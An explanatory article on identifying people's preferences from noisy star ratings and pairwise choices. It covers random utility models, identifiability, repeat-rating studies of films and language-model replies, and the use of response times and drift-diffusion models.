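# Identifying and distinguishing user preferences from noisy ratings

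## What does it mean to identify a preference from noisy ratings?

Preference identification is the problem of working out what people like from answers that are partly random. A film service asks users to rate films with stars, a market researcher asks shoppers which of two packages they prefer, and a company training a language model asks paid raters which of two replies is better. Some of these people will answer differently if asked the same question a month later. Researchers therefore treat each answer as a mixture of a *latent preference* and *response noise*. The latent preference is the stable liking or ranking that researchers assume lies behind a person's answers but do not observe directly. Response noise is the variation in one person's answers to the same question while the latent preference stays the same.

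The division between preference and noise is an assumption. Someone who gives a film four stars in March and three in June may have answered imprecisely without changing their opinion, or may now like it less. Only the imprecision counts as response noise. A service that mistakes noise for preference will tailor its suggestions to accidental variation, while one that makes the opposite mistake will average away real differences between its users. *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017) argues that users' uncertainty about their own ratings also makes recommender systems harder to tell apart as they improve.

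### Ratings, comparisons and their models

Star ratings have the simpler model. If *v* is a person's latent value for a film, then on any one occasion

rating = *v* + noise,

where the noise averages zero over many occasions. Someone with a latent value of 3.6 might give four stars six times out of ten and three stars the other four times. The noise is then +0.4 or −0.6, and the average rating comes out at 3.6. This additive model is only an approximation, because the scale has ends. A person whose latent value is exactly 5 cannot err upwards, so noise that averages zero would have to be zero every time.

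A comparison requires less of a person, who only has to say which of A and B they prefer. The quantity to model is the *win probability*, the chance that a given person picks A over B on one occasion. The usual explanation of this probability dates back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) describes it as follows. Each option has a true strength, the person perceives that strength with some error, and they pick the option that looks stronger at that moment. Economists call the strength *utility*. A *random utility model* is any model in which a person picks the option whose utility plus a random term is highest.

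What distinguishes one random utility model from another is the distribution of the random term. Thurstone used the normal bell curve. If the random terms instead follow a Gumbel distribution, which arises as the maximum of many small independent influences, the result is the *Bradley–Terry model*:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*u*(A) − *u*(B)))).

Here *u*(A) and *u*(B) are the utilities, and the right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A utility difference of 0 gives a win probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1928 for rating chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes it as the predominant model today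 for learning from human comparisons of language-model replies.

The Bradley–Terry model implies that odds multiply across comparisons. If a person favours A over B at odds of 3 to 2 (60%) and B over C at 2 to 1 (67%), the odds for A over C must be 3 to 1 (75%). Real people's choices may not follow this rule. If someone usually picks A over B, B over C and C over A, no assignment of utilities in this model fits their choices.

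### What "identifiable" means

An unknown quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the type in hand would determine it uniquely. This definition follows *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of how econometricians use the word "identification". For the film service, the question is whether it would know what its users prefer if it could collect as many answers as it liked. That depends on the type of data it collects. A preference that a million one-off answers can't determine may be identifiable if each person answers the same question a few times.

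Identification fails when two different models are *observationally equivalent*, meaning that they give every possible data set of a given kind the same probability. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in the economics dictionary entry *identification*, give an example where the average of the measurements is the difference between two unknown numbers. If the average is 2, the numbers could be 5 and 3, or 12 and 10, and more measurements won't show which. The difference is still identifiable. Dufour and Hsiao's general rule is that a feature of a model is identifiable when it is the same in all observationally equivalent models, even if nothing else about them is.

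Sometimes the data only narrow a quantity to a range. *Identification in Stochastic Choice* (Caradonna and Turansick, 2026) gives an example in which voters choose among four transport policies: rail, buses, a congestion charge and bicycle lanes. Every voter ranks rail and buses above the other two, but voters differ on the order within each pair. 5/8 of them prefer rail to buses, and 5/8 prefer bicycle lanes to the charge. The group with both preferences, called suburban commuters, could be anywhere from 1/4 to 5/8 of the population. Straw polls on every subset of the four policies would not shrink that range, because vote shares show how many people hold each preference but not how many hold both. The voters' responses contain no noise, so the uncertainty comes entirely from seeing vote totals instead of each individual's choices.

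Models that predict different data are *distinguishable*, meaning that we can tell them apart with small error given enough answers, but the number needed can be large. In the example above, where A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 67% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A beats C 75.0% of the time. Thurstone's model, fitted to the same two figures, predicts about 75.3%. We would need about 20,000 answers on that third pair just to bring the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) down to the size of the gap. Hamilton and colleagues remark that the two models usually give very similar fits in practice, which is why the choice between them is often a matter of convenience.

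### Unlimited data, finite data and computation

That example mixes two questions that are best kept separate: whether unlimited data would identify the preference and, if so, how much data is needed. A third question is whether an algorithm can find the answer in reasonable time.

Lewbel puts identification logically before estimation, since no statistical method can recover what the data do not determine. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) follows the same order for artificial agents that learn from human comparisons, defining identifiability without reference to the learning algorithm. It calls a preference model identifiable if an infinite and exhaustive set of comparisons would be enough to infer a reward function (a numerical score for behaviour) equivalent in its effects to the true one.

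The number of answers needed to detect an identifiable preference depends on how strong it is. With 100 answers, a win probability of 60% is about two standard errors from a coin toss, while a win probability of 51% needs around 10,000 answers to be equally clear. For language-model training, Pukdee and colleagues found that the number of comparisons a learner needs depends on the margin, which is roughly how clearly the better option of a pair wins, and on how well the compared pairs connect the options to one another. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) shows that, under some regularity conditions, any preference consistent with a growing set of pairwise choices converges to the one that generated them, but convergence alone does not establish how many choices a researcher needs to collect.

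Computation can fail even when there is enough data. One way to describe a population is to list every possible ranking of the options and the share of people who hold it. Four options have 24 rankings, and ten have 3,628,800. Caradonna and Turansick point out that searching directly over all those shares may become too hard as the number of options grows. Their theorem is useful partly because it describes the equivalent populations with far fewer unknowns, only one in the transport example.

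When a fitting procedure goes wrong, it is not always obvious which of these is to blame. One useful check is to generate artificial comparisons from known parameters and then try to recover them, as *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) does. Its algorithm succeeded in most settings, but failed when there were many underlying orderings with highly correlated scores, and also when noise dominated the comparisons. The failure under heavy noise looks like a shortage of informative data, which a better algorithm might not fix. Strongly correlated orderings are nearly the same ordering, so that failure may come partly from near-equivalence as well as from the search.

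### Ambiguities that do no harm

Some failures of identification are harmless. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person with utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for films A, B and C picks A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 88% of the time. Adding 100 to every utility leaves the differences between them unchanged, and therefore the probabilities too, so the two sets of utilities are observationally equivalent. Comparisons can recover utilities only up to an additive constant. The usual remedy is to set one film's utility to zero and measure the others relative to it.

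The scale of the utilities is arbitrary too, because doubling them along with the random terms changes no choice. The Bradley–Terry formula sets the scale by fixing the spread of the random terms in advance, so its utilities are measured in units of noise. A difference of 1 might therefore reflect a mild preference reported carefully or a strong one reported carelessly.

Lewbel calls such conventions free normalisations, provided that nothing of interest depends on them. That proviso has teeth. In his example, utility stands for the number of dollars a person would pay for a product, and then an arbitrary scale gives the wrong answer to the very question under study. The additive constant can cause trouble in a similar way:

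- Each person has their own constant. If Ann's utility for a film comes out at 2 and Ben's at 5, their comparisons give no grounds for saying that Ben likes it more.
- Each disconnected group of options has its own constant. If users compare comedies only with comedies and dramas only with dramas, one could add 5 to every comedy without disturbing a single prediction, and no quantity of such data would show whether people prefer the best comedy to the best drama.

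In the additive model with noise that averages zero, the long-run average of a person's star ratings of one film is their latent value for it, so ratings identify the level of that value as well as differences between films. But people may also differ in how generous they are with stars. An average of 4 could reflect a latent value of 3.5 from a rater who habitually adds half a star, or 4.5 from one who habitually subtracts half a star. If the habit is the same for every film, it cancels when we subtract a person's rating of one film from their rating of another, so we can again recover only differences.

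### An ambiguity that does harm

Now suppose a service draws 100 people at random from a large population and asks each of them once whether they prefer A or B. Sixty pick A. The service has *pooled data*, meaning answers from many people with no record of which answers came from the same person. Here are two accounts of the population:

- 60% of people firmly prefer A and always pick it, and 40% firmly prefer B and always pick that.
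- Everyone has the same mild leaning towards A and picks it with a win probability of 60%, which in the Bradley–Terry model is a utility difference of about 0.4.

In both populations, a randomly drawn person picks A with probability 0.6, independently of the next person drawn. Asking each person once therefore cannot distinguish the two populations, and asking a million people once each would only estimate the 60% more precisely. All the variation in the firmly split population is *persistent disagreement*, which comes from stable differences between people, while all the variation in the uniformly leaning one is response noise.

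*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out how far this ambiguity extends. It also allows for people who have no preference but must choose because the form forces them to. With a 60–40 result for A, up to 80% of the population could be in that position. If they choose by coin toss, they supply 40 of A's 60 points, and the remaining 20% of people, who all firmly prefer A, supply the other 20. The paper also proves that any statistical test that uses pooled forced choices to tell two observationally equivalent populations apart will be wrong at least half the time for at least one of them.

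Unlike the additive constant, this ambiguity affects what the service should do. If the population is firmly split, showing everyone A always gives 40% of users the option they like less, and tailoring is worth some expense. If everyone leans the same way, tailoring doesn't help. Asking the same people again can distinguish the two cases, but only under an assumption about how a person's two answers are related.

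### Independent answers from a fixed preference

Most results in this field assume that a person's *repeated answers* to the same question are independent given a fixed latent preference, like tosses of the same coin. In Saravanan and colleagues' version, each person has a stable type, and if you know the type, the first answer gives no further information about the second. Hamilton and colleagues describe the corresponding condition in the Bradley–Terry model, where comparisons are independent given the strengths of the options.

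The independence assumption rules out several common effects. People may remember their earlier answer and repeat it to be consistent. A bad mood can affect every answer in a sitting, and seeing a question once can change how someone thinks about it the next time. Memory can bring back the 60–40 puzzle. Under independence, a person with a 60% win probability for A picks the same option twice with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. If that person remembers the first answer and repeats it, the probability is 100%, the same as for someone with a firm preference. A population of people who each lean 60–40 towards A and repeat their first answers would then be observationally equivalent to one in which 60% firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B.

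## How often do people contradict their own ratings?

Hill, Stead and colleagues (1995) ran into this problem with memory in an early repeat study of film ratings. *Recommending And Evaluating Choices In A Virtual Community Of Use* describes their video recommender, to which users emailed ratings from 1 to 10 and received suggestions in reply. Six weeks after 100 early users had first sent ratings, the researchers asked them to rate the same list again. Only 22 did, and three sent ratings that correlated perfectly with their first set. The researchers judged that these were copies and excluded them.

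For the other 19 people, the correlation between first and second ratings was 0.83. In the additive model, if the noise is independent and equally large both times, this correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from latent values:

correlation = variance of latent values / (variance of latent values + variance of noise).

On that reading, noise made up about 17% of the variance. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points, the noise in a single rating would have had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. But the correlation can be high even when people contradict their ratings. Someone who rated every film one point lower the second time would still have a correlation of 1. The correlation also depends on which films people rate. If someone rates only films they love, the latent values are close together, so the same amount of noise produces a lower correlation.

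In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley and colleagues (2003) studied how the design of a rating page affects ratings on the film site MovieLens. Sami's university lecture slides, *Explanations and Interface Variations* (2009), give their figure for consistency on re-rated films as 60%. Users were more consistent when the site showed them an accurate prediction of their rating. In another experiment, the researchers randomly raised some displayed predictions, lowered others and left the rest unchanged, and users' ratings moved in the same direction as the changes. Some of the consistency in a repeat study may therefore come from what the site displays.

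In *I like it... I like it not* (2009), Xavier Amatriain, Josep Pujol and Nuria Oliver had people rate the same films in several sessions. The root-mean-square error between a person's own sessions (the square root of the average squared difference) ranged from 0.557 to 0.8156 stars. This difference includes noise from both ratings. If the noise is independent, dividing by √2 gives the standard deviation of the noise in a single rating, which is 0.39 to 0.58 stars. They also analysed how the error varied with the order of the films and the time between sessions. Order could matter because it changes which films a person has just been thinking about, and time could matter because tastes may change.

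A much larger set of second ratings comes from Moviepilot, a commercial film recommender. *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior* (Said and Bellogín, 2018) describes a survey in April and May 2011 that asked users to re-rate films they had already rated, on a scale from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. It collected 6,299 second ratings from 306 users on 2,329 films. Users could skip any film, and the data include only users who re-rated at least 20 films, which may have favoured confident and careful raters.

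Said and Bellogín list several reasons why a second rating might differ from the first, including changes of taste, mood and social influence, but treat them all as noise for convenience. This tends to overstate response noise, while their formula understates it. The formula averages the squared distances of the two ratings from their mean, and because that mean is calculated from the same two ratings, the result is on average half the true noise variance. If a film gets a 6 and then an 8, the formula gives a variance of 1, while the usual small-sample correction gives 2.

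### Five ratings of the same trailer

Two ratings of a film can show that someone changed their answer, but they give little idea of how noisy that person's ratings are. For *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, Kevin Jasberg and Sergej Sizov collected five ratings of each item from each person. They recruited 67 people from Germany, Austria and Switzerland through a crowdsourcing site. The participants watched ten trailers for popular films and television shows and rated them out of five stars, in five rounds. The researchers recorded ratings for only five of the trailers, which gave them 1,675 ratings. The other five trailers were distractors, meant to make earlier answers harder to remember.

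The paper reports that about 35% of users rated consistently, about 50% used two different star ratings, and 15% used three or more. These shares probably describe user–trailer pairs rather than users, because 213 of the 335 pairs showed some variation, leaving 122 (36%) with the same rating all five times. Consistency also varied by trailer, with about half the participants giving the same rating every time to the steadiest trailer and only about one in ten doing so for the least steady.

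Five ratings offer more chances to differ than two, so this doesn't mean that two ratings by the same person differ two times out of three. Suppose everyone gives their usual rating 81% of the time and one particular other rating the remaining 19%. About 35% would then give the same rating in all five rounds (0.81⁵), as in the experiment. But any two of a person's ratings would match 69% of the time (0.81² + 0.19²), which is not far from the 60% on MovieLens.

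Jasberg and Sizov also calculated the variance of each set of five ratings. The variances roughly followed an exponential distribution with a rate of 2.11, so there were many small values and a few large ones. The mean of that distribution is 1/2.11, or about 0.47, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.7 stars. An exponential distribution has no spike at zero, so it can only describe the pairs that varied at all. (The paper also calls this a power law, but a power law would have many more extreme values.)

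Jasberg and Sizov conclude that many users have low uncertainty and a few have very high uncertainty. That may be true, but we would see some of this pattern even if everyone were equally noisy. With five ratings each, some people would look steady and others erratic by chance, and the estimated variances would cluster at low values with a tail of high ones. If the noise is normal, a 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation estimated from five ratings runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, so an estimate of 0.7 stars is compatible with anything from about 0.4 to 2.

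In the same experiment, reported in *Probabilistic Perspectives on Collecting Human Uncertainty in Predictive Data Mining*, Jasberg and Sizov (2017) also tried to measure uncertainty without repeated ratings. They asked participants how confident they were that each of the five possible star ratings suited the trailer. By this measure, participants were all about equally unsure, at around 1.3 stars. Jasberg and Sizov suggest that ordinary star ratings hide uncertainty because they force a single choice. For example, someone torn between three and four stars, but leaning towards four, might click four every time.

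That explanation is plausible, but the form could account for much of the 1.3. People scored their confidence in each star rating from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted the rating that many times. A person who was completely sure of three stars would enter 5 for three stars and 1 for each of the others, which gives a standard deviation of 1.05 stars rather than zero. The re-ratings are probably a better guide to how much answers vary in practice.

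### Comparisons of language-model answers

The 2026 repeat studies of language-model answers are much smaller. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) examines whether people prefer chatbot replies that draw on personal information from earlier conversations. Participants compared pairs of replies to their own past queries, rating one reply much better or slightly better than the other, or the two about the same. Ten participants returned three days later and judged some of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

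They preferred the same reply both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68.0%. This share is the *retest agreement*. It varied with how strongly people had felt the first time:

| First answer | Same reply preferred again | Retest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |

The remaining 32% may include ties as well as reversals, because a second answer of "about the same" also counts as a failure to agree. In the study's main data, 18% of judgments were ties. Someone who guessed at random, with ties that often, would repeat their first preference only about 41% of the time, so 68% is further above chance than a comparison with 50% would suggest. In a study without ties, if every preference were equally strong, retest agreement of 68% would imply a win probability of 80%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

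The margin of error on the 68% is about 11 percentage points either way if we treat the 75 comparisons as independent, and it is probably wider because only ten people supplied them. The difference between the two rows of the table is about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. A random utility model does predict a difference in this direction, since noise should overturn a large difference in utility less often than a small one. The researchers found the difference convincing enough to test their models only on pairs where people had called one reply much better. They had also selected pairs whose replies differed substantially, so retest agreement on ordinary pairs might be lower.

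Some of this inconsistency may have little to do with taste, since people also change their ratings of how similar two replies are, a question that leaves less room for personal preference than which reply is better. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated similarity on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the replies in reverse order. They gave the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 of 24 for form and 19 of 24 for meaning. On average, the ratings moved by a third of a point or less. When the two replies were identical, and the right answer was therefore obvious, annotators gave the top score in 46 of 48 cases.

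Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some annotators have no preference to report and answer because the task requires it. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common method of training language models on people's ratings.) As a precedent, they cite a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that the correlation between people's answers to political survey questions at different times was quite low on several issues.

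Ghafouri and colleagues also found that inconsistency in two rating datasets was systematic. Excluding the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If those annotators differed from the others only by having more noise that averages zero, removing them should have left the averages roughly unchanged. The shift is good evidence that they differed in some other way too. It doesn't show that they lacked preferences, because their opinions may have been both different and less consistent.

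### Noise, changing tastes, memory and context

A repeat study measures only the difference between a person's answers, and response noise is one of several possible causes of that difference. The additive model implies that the average squared difference between two ratings is twice the noise variance, provided the noise is independent and the latent preference is fixed. For example, if a typical difference is 0.7 stars, the average squared difference is about 0.5, so the noise variance is about 0.25 and its standard deviation is about 0.5 stars. When these assumptions fail, the estimate is wrong in predictable ways.

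**Real changes of taste make the noise estimate too high.** Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 stars and people's latent values change by a typical 0.5 stars between sessions. The average squared difference between their two ratings rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A researcher who assumes tastes are fixed will estimate the noise at 0.61 stars instead of 0.5.

**Memory makes the estimate of how often people contradict themselves too low.** In the earlier example of people who each lean 60–40 towards A, retest agreement would rise from 52% to 76% if half of them remembered and repeated their first answers. A researcher who assumed independent answers would conclude that the typical win probability is 86% rather than 60%, mistaking a mild leaning for a strong preference.

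Memory may be less of a problem with unfamiliar text than with films. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two chatbot replies and then explained their choice. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the reply they had rejected and presented it as their choice. Participants failed to detect 91% of the 200 swaps. Nobody chose again, so this was not a retest, and the page showed only one reply, so people had nothing to compare it with. Some explanations also fitted the original choice better than the swapped one, which suggests that people remembered more than they reported. Still, if people can lose track of a choice this quickly, many will probably not remember it three days later.

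**Context can bias the noise estimate in either direction.** Anything about the occasion that sways an answer, such as mood, wording, or which reply is on the left, makes the noise look too small if it pushes both answers the same way, and too large if it changes between them. For example, a person who tends to pick the reply on the left will seem consistent if the replies stay in place, but will seem to contradict themselves if the replies swap sides. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that random utility models do not separate such systematic variation from a weak preference. Whether to count it as noise depends on the purpose. A service that always shows its predictions may want to know how people rate under that influence, while a researcher who wants the latent preference has to remove it.

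The first session can also influence answers in the second. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people chose between two faces, accepted the other face as their choice when the two were swapped, and then carried the false preference over into later choices. Asking people to explain an answer might have a similar but milder effect, by committing them to reasons that they then apply again. That would make the noise look smaller, even if they had forgotten the answer.

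A longer gap between sessions weakens people's memory of their earlier ratings but gives their tastes more time to change, so it is hard to deal with both problems together. One solution is to use several gaps. Suppose the average squared difference between ratings is 0.6 after one month and 0.7 after two. If tastes change at random, so that the average squared change grows in proportion to time, they contribute 0.1 per month. Subtracting that leaves 0.5 for a gap of zero, which again implies noise of 0.5 stars. But if some people still remember their ratings after one month, the one-month figure will be too low, and the calculation will overestimate how fast tastes change and underestimate the noise.

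Even perfectly consistent raters may not be answering the question the researcher had in mind. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could repeat the same ratings every time, so a repeat study would find no noise. Their disagreement would then look like a difference in preferences, when they may only have read the instructions differently.

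## Can one person's preferences be recovered when the noise is unknown?

Suppose none of those problems arises. Ann understands the question as the researcher meant it, her tastes are stable, and her repeated answers are independent. She compares the same films as often as we like, so we know her win probabilities exactly, but we don't know the distribution of her response noise.

### Noise as a measure of strength

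If Ann's answers contained no noise, she would pick A over B every time and B over C every time. We would learn only that she ranks them A, B, C, because she would make the same choices whether her utilities were 3, 2 and 1 or 100, 2 and 1.

Noise makes a person's answers more informative. Suppose she picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. If we know that her noise follows the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model, the utility differences are about 1 and 2, so the second gap is about twice the first. If she were perfectly consistent, she would always pick A over B and B over C, and we would learn only the order of the three options.

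The catch is that this model fixes the spread of the noise in advance. If the spread is an unknown *s*, the curve becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*/*s*)),

where *d* is the utility difference. Ann's choices determine only the ratio *d*/*s*, so a win probability of 73% implies a difference of 1 if *s* is 1, and a difference of 2 if *s* is 2.

Even without knowing *s*, we can recover the ratio of the two gaps if *s* is the same for both pairs. Doubling *s* doubles both gaps, so the gap between B and C is still twice the gap between A and B. But if Ann finds B and C harder to compare than A and B, *s* differs between the pairs and we lose the ratio too. The ratio also depends slightly on the shape of the curve. Under Thurstone's normal noise it would be about 1.9 instead of 2, a difference that takes a lot of data to detect.

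We can predict Ann's choices between these films without knowing the missing scale, but it matters if we want to know whether she cares more than Ben does, or whether the better film is worth an extra $2 to her. We can answer the second question by adding prices to the comparison. If Ann is equally likely to choose A at $5 or B at $3, and her noise is symmetric, then A is worth $2 more to her than B, however noisy her choices are.

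### When the noise could have any shape

Now suppose that we don't know the shape of the noise at all. Call A's utility minus B's on one occasion, noise included, the *realised difference*. Ann picks A whenever it is positive. Suppose it is +1 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. She picks A 60% of the time, but the average difference is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2,

so on average B has the higher utility. If the −2 were −1 instead, the average would be +0.2 and she would pick A just as often. Her win probability depends on how often the realised difference is positive, and not on how far it is from zero.

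A bigger majority doesn't solve the problem. If the realised difference is +1 in 99% of cases and −100 in the other 1%, Ann picks A 99% of the time, but the average difference is still slightly negative. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) starts from the general form of this result, which specialists already knew. If the noise can have any distribution and a person sometimes picks each of two options, their choices reveal no preference between them.

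Lopsided noise can arise in ordinary settings. In an example from Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, someone chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a lottery ticket that pays 20 with a probability of 1 in 20. The utility of an amount *m* is *m* to the power *α*, and *α* varies uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4 from one occasion to the next. Whenever *α* is below 1, which happens 60% of the time, the person dislikes risk and takes the sure payment. The ticket's utility can exceed the sure payment's by up to 2.31 but never falls short of it by more than 0.83, and on average it is higher by about 0.05. A researcher who assumed symmetric noise would conclude that the person prefers the sure payment.

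Assumptions about noise have also changed the results of real studies. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite Buschena and Zilberman (2000), who compared expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, with rival theories. The rivals fitted the data better when Buschena and Zilberman assumed that every choice was equally noisy, but not when they let the noise vary between choices.

The difficulty arguably comes from equating the latent preference with average utility. If we defined Ann's preference as whatever she picks most often, the 60% would be enough to identify it. Which definition is better depends on why her choices vary. If Ann misperceives the films and her errors average zero, her average utility is what she would perceive without error. If the variation comes from her moods, both the average and the 60% are relevant. A service that had to show her the same film every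 time should show B, but asking her each evening would be better.

### How response times can help

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues propose recording how long each choice takes. Psychologists have found in many experiments that people answer easy questions faster than hard ones, whether they are judging which of two numbers is larger or choosing a favourite colour. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that people likewise answer faster the further the realised difference is from zero, and that this relationship is the same whichever option the person chooses. The researcher doesn't need to know its exact form.

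In the 60–40 example, Ann picks B only when she likes it better by 2, and picks A only when she likes it better by 1, so her choices of B should be faster than her choices of A. If they are slow, we can rule out this kind of lopsided noise.

To state the condition exactly, let *p* be the probability that Ann picks *x* over *y*. Let F(*x*)(*t*) be the share of her choices of *x* that she makes within time *t*, and F(*y*)(*t*) the same for *y*. Her choices reveal a preference for *x* if

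F(*y*)(*t*) ≤ *p*/(1 − *p*) × F(*x*)(*t*) for every *t*.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *p* shows that the condition means that Ann picks *x* at least as often as *y* within any time limit. When *p* is 50%, choices of *y* must be no faster than choices of *x*. When *p* is 60%, the factor on the right is 1.5, so choices of *y* can be somewhat faster.

The proof uses the fact that answering within a time limit means the realised difference is at least a certain size, in one direction or the other. If the condition holds for every time limit, then for every size *d*, differences of +*d* or more are at least as common as differences of −*d* or less. Adding those probabilities over all sizes gives each side's contribution to the average. The positive side contributes at least as much as the negative side, so the average can't be below zero.

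Suppose Ann takes three seconds when the realised difference is 1 and two seconds when it is 2. Within two and a half seconds she has picked B in 40% of all trials and A in none. The condition fails, so we don't wrongly conclude that she prefers A, but we don't discover that she prefers B either. With a long enough time limit, A always comes out ahead, because she picks it more often overall. The condition can therefore confirm that she prefers the option she picks more often or leave the question open, but it can never show that she prefers the other one.

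Overturning it requires more knowledge of the link between time and difficulty. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) shows what can be recovered with each degree of knowledge. If we know exactly how long Ann takes at each size of difference, we can recover the whole distribution of realised differences, including the average of −0.2. If we know the link except for its scale, we can still recover the sign of the average. If we know only that the link is the same for both options, we have to rely on a stricter requirement such as the condition above.

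Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that if the noise is symmetric and the link holds, the condition is always satisfied for the option with the higher utility. A researcher who believes in the Bradley–Terry model would therefore reach the same conclusions with or without the condition. The result also holds when response times contain extra random variation, such as from a moment's distraction, if that variation is unrelated to the utilities and the realised difference can take any value.

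### What symmetric and common noise add

If we assume the noise is symmetric, Ann's majority choice between two films reveals which she prefers. We can then use response times to rank films she has never compared. Suppose she usually picks A over C and B over C. For each pair, we find the response time within which she picked the winner in half of all trials, including those where she picked C. If that time is two seconds for A and three seconds for B, she prefers A to B.

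This is because Ann's fastest choices of A occur when the realised difference between A and C is largest. The time by which these choices make up half of all trials corresponds to the median difference, which equals the average difference if the noise is symmetric. A shorter time therefore means a larger average difference, provided that response time depends on difficulty in the same way for both pairs. Comparing mean response times would not work, because Ann picks A and B with different frequencies.

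A stronger assumption is that the noise has the same distribution for every pair, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Win probabilities alone are then enough to rank A and B, since the better film beats C more often. Response times also let us predict how often Ann will pick A over B, without knowing whether the noise is logistic, normal or something else. In the example, she picks B over C within three seconds in half of all trials. If she picks A over C within three seconds in 70% of all trials, she should pick A over B 70% of the time.

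These methods still don't determine the scale of the utilities. If we doubled every utility and adjusted the link between utility and time to match, the choices and times would stay the same.

The *drift-diffusion model*, which psychologists use for quick decisions, goes further by specifying the link. In this model, evidence builds up over time, drifting towards the better option but with random fluctuations, until it reaches a boundary and the person answers. If the drift is *μ*, the boundaries are at +*b* and −*b*, and the fluctuations have a standard size, then

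win probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*bμ*)),

average decision time = (*b*/*μ*) × tanh(*bμ*),

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a curve that levels off at 1. The drift represents strength of preference, and the distance to the boundaries represents care. A win probability of 73% could come from a mild preference and a careful person (*μ* = 0.5, *b* = 1) or from a stronger preference and a hasty person (*μ* = 1, *b* = 0.5). Their choices look the same, but the careful person takes 0.92 units of time on average and the hasty one takes 0.23. To use this in practice, we would have to subtract the time spent reading and clicking. We would also have to assume that the random fluctuations are the same size in both people, so the problem of scale has moved rather than disappeared.

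Machine-learning researchers have adopted this model to learn more from each comparison. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) reports that response times are particularly useful when preferences are strong. Someone with a strong preference almost always makes the same choice, so their choices alone contain little information about how strong it is. With boundaries at 1, raising the drift from 2 to 3 increases the win probability only from 98.2% to 99.8%, but cuts the average decision time by almost a third.

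*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) applies the same idea to reward models, which are trained on human comparisons to score a system's outputs. Its method is designed so that small errors in modelling the response times don't bias the learned rewards. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times only as a sign of how strong a preference is, without modelling their full distribution.

### When time is not a guide to difficulty

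All these results depend on the link between time and difficulty, and the condition for a single pair can lead to a wrong conclusion if that link differs between the options. Ann's average utility, for example, is higher for B. Suppose A is always on the left, where she clicks two seconds faster. Her choices of A now take one second instead of three, while her choices of B still take two. She then picks A at least as often as B within any time limit, so the condition is satisfied and we wrongly conclude that she prefers A. Swapping the sides at random would remove this bias.

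Other causes are harder to remove. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues mention choices where one option is obviously better in every respect, so people answer quickly even if the difference in utility is small. They also mention impulsive answers and reading time. A long description might make an option slow to choose regardless of its appeal.

Collecting more answers about the same pair won't reveal such a failure, because any combination of win probability and response times for a single pair fits some random utility model with a link of the assumed kind, as Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove. Answers about several pairs can conflict with the model, for example if the condition reveals a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A. Benkert and colleagues describe experiments in which a sizable fraction of the choices that violated transitivity passed the response-time condition. The experimenters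 concluded that these people really had cyclical preferences. That is possible, but differences in how quickly people recognise or read the options could in principle produce the same pattern.

The drift-diffusion model makes stronger predictions, so it can fail in more ways. Hellmann and Pachur note in *When does the drift diffusion model fail in risky choice?* that researchers have rarely checked how well it fits response times in choices between gambles. They set out to check this using 199,157 choices by 1,388 people.

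### Tests on real choices

The most direct test of these methods uses John Clithero's 2018 experiment on snacks. Benkert and colleagues report that, among the pairs where people's choices varied, just over 60% satisfied the response-time condition. For the remaining pairs, a researcher could not tell which snack the person preferred without assuming something about the noise.

In the same data, 31 people each chose between one reference snack and each of 17 others. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used these choices and their response times to rank the 17 snacks for each person and predict the person's choices between new pairs of these snacks. About 80% of the predictions were correct, compared with about 74% for a conventional logit model, which assumes logistic noise.

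Many of the 80% were easy cases, where the person preferred one snack to the reference and the reference to the other. When Benkert and colleagues looked only at pairs whose order had to be inferred from response times, about 65% of the predictions were correct. Accuracy rose towards 100% as they restricted the test to pairs with larger differences in response time. This fits their suspicion that the link varies somewhat between pairs, since such variation is less likely to produce a large difference. But accuracy would also rise if the link were the same for every pair, because larger gaps in utility make the choices themselves more predictable.

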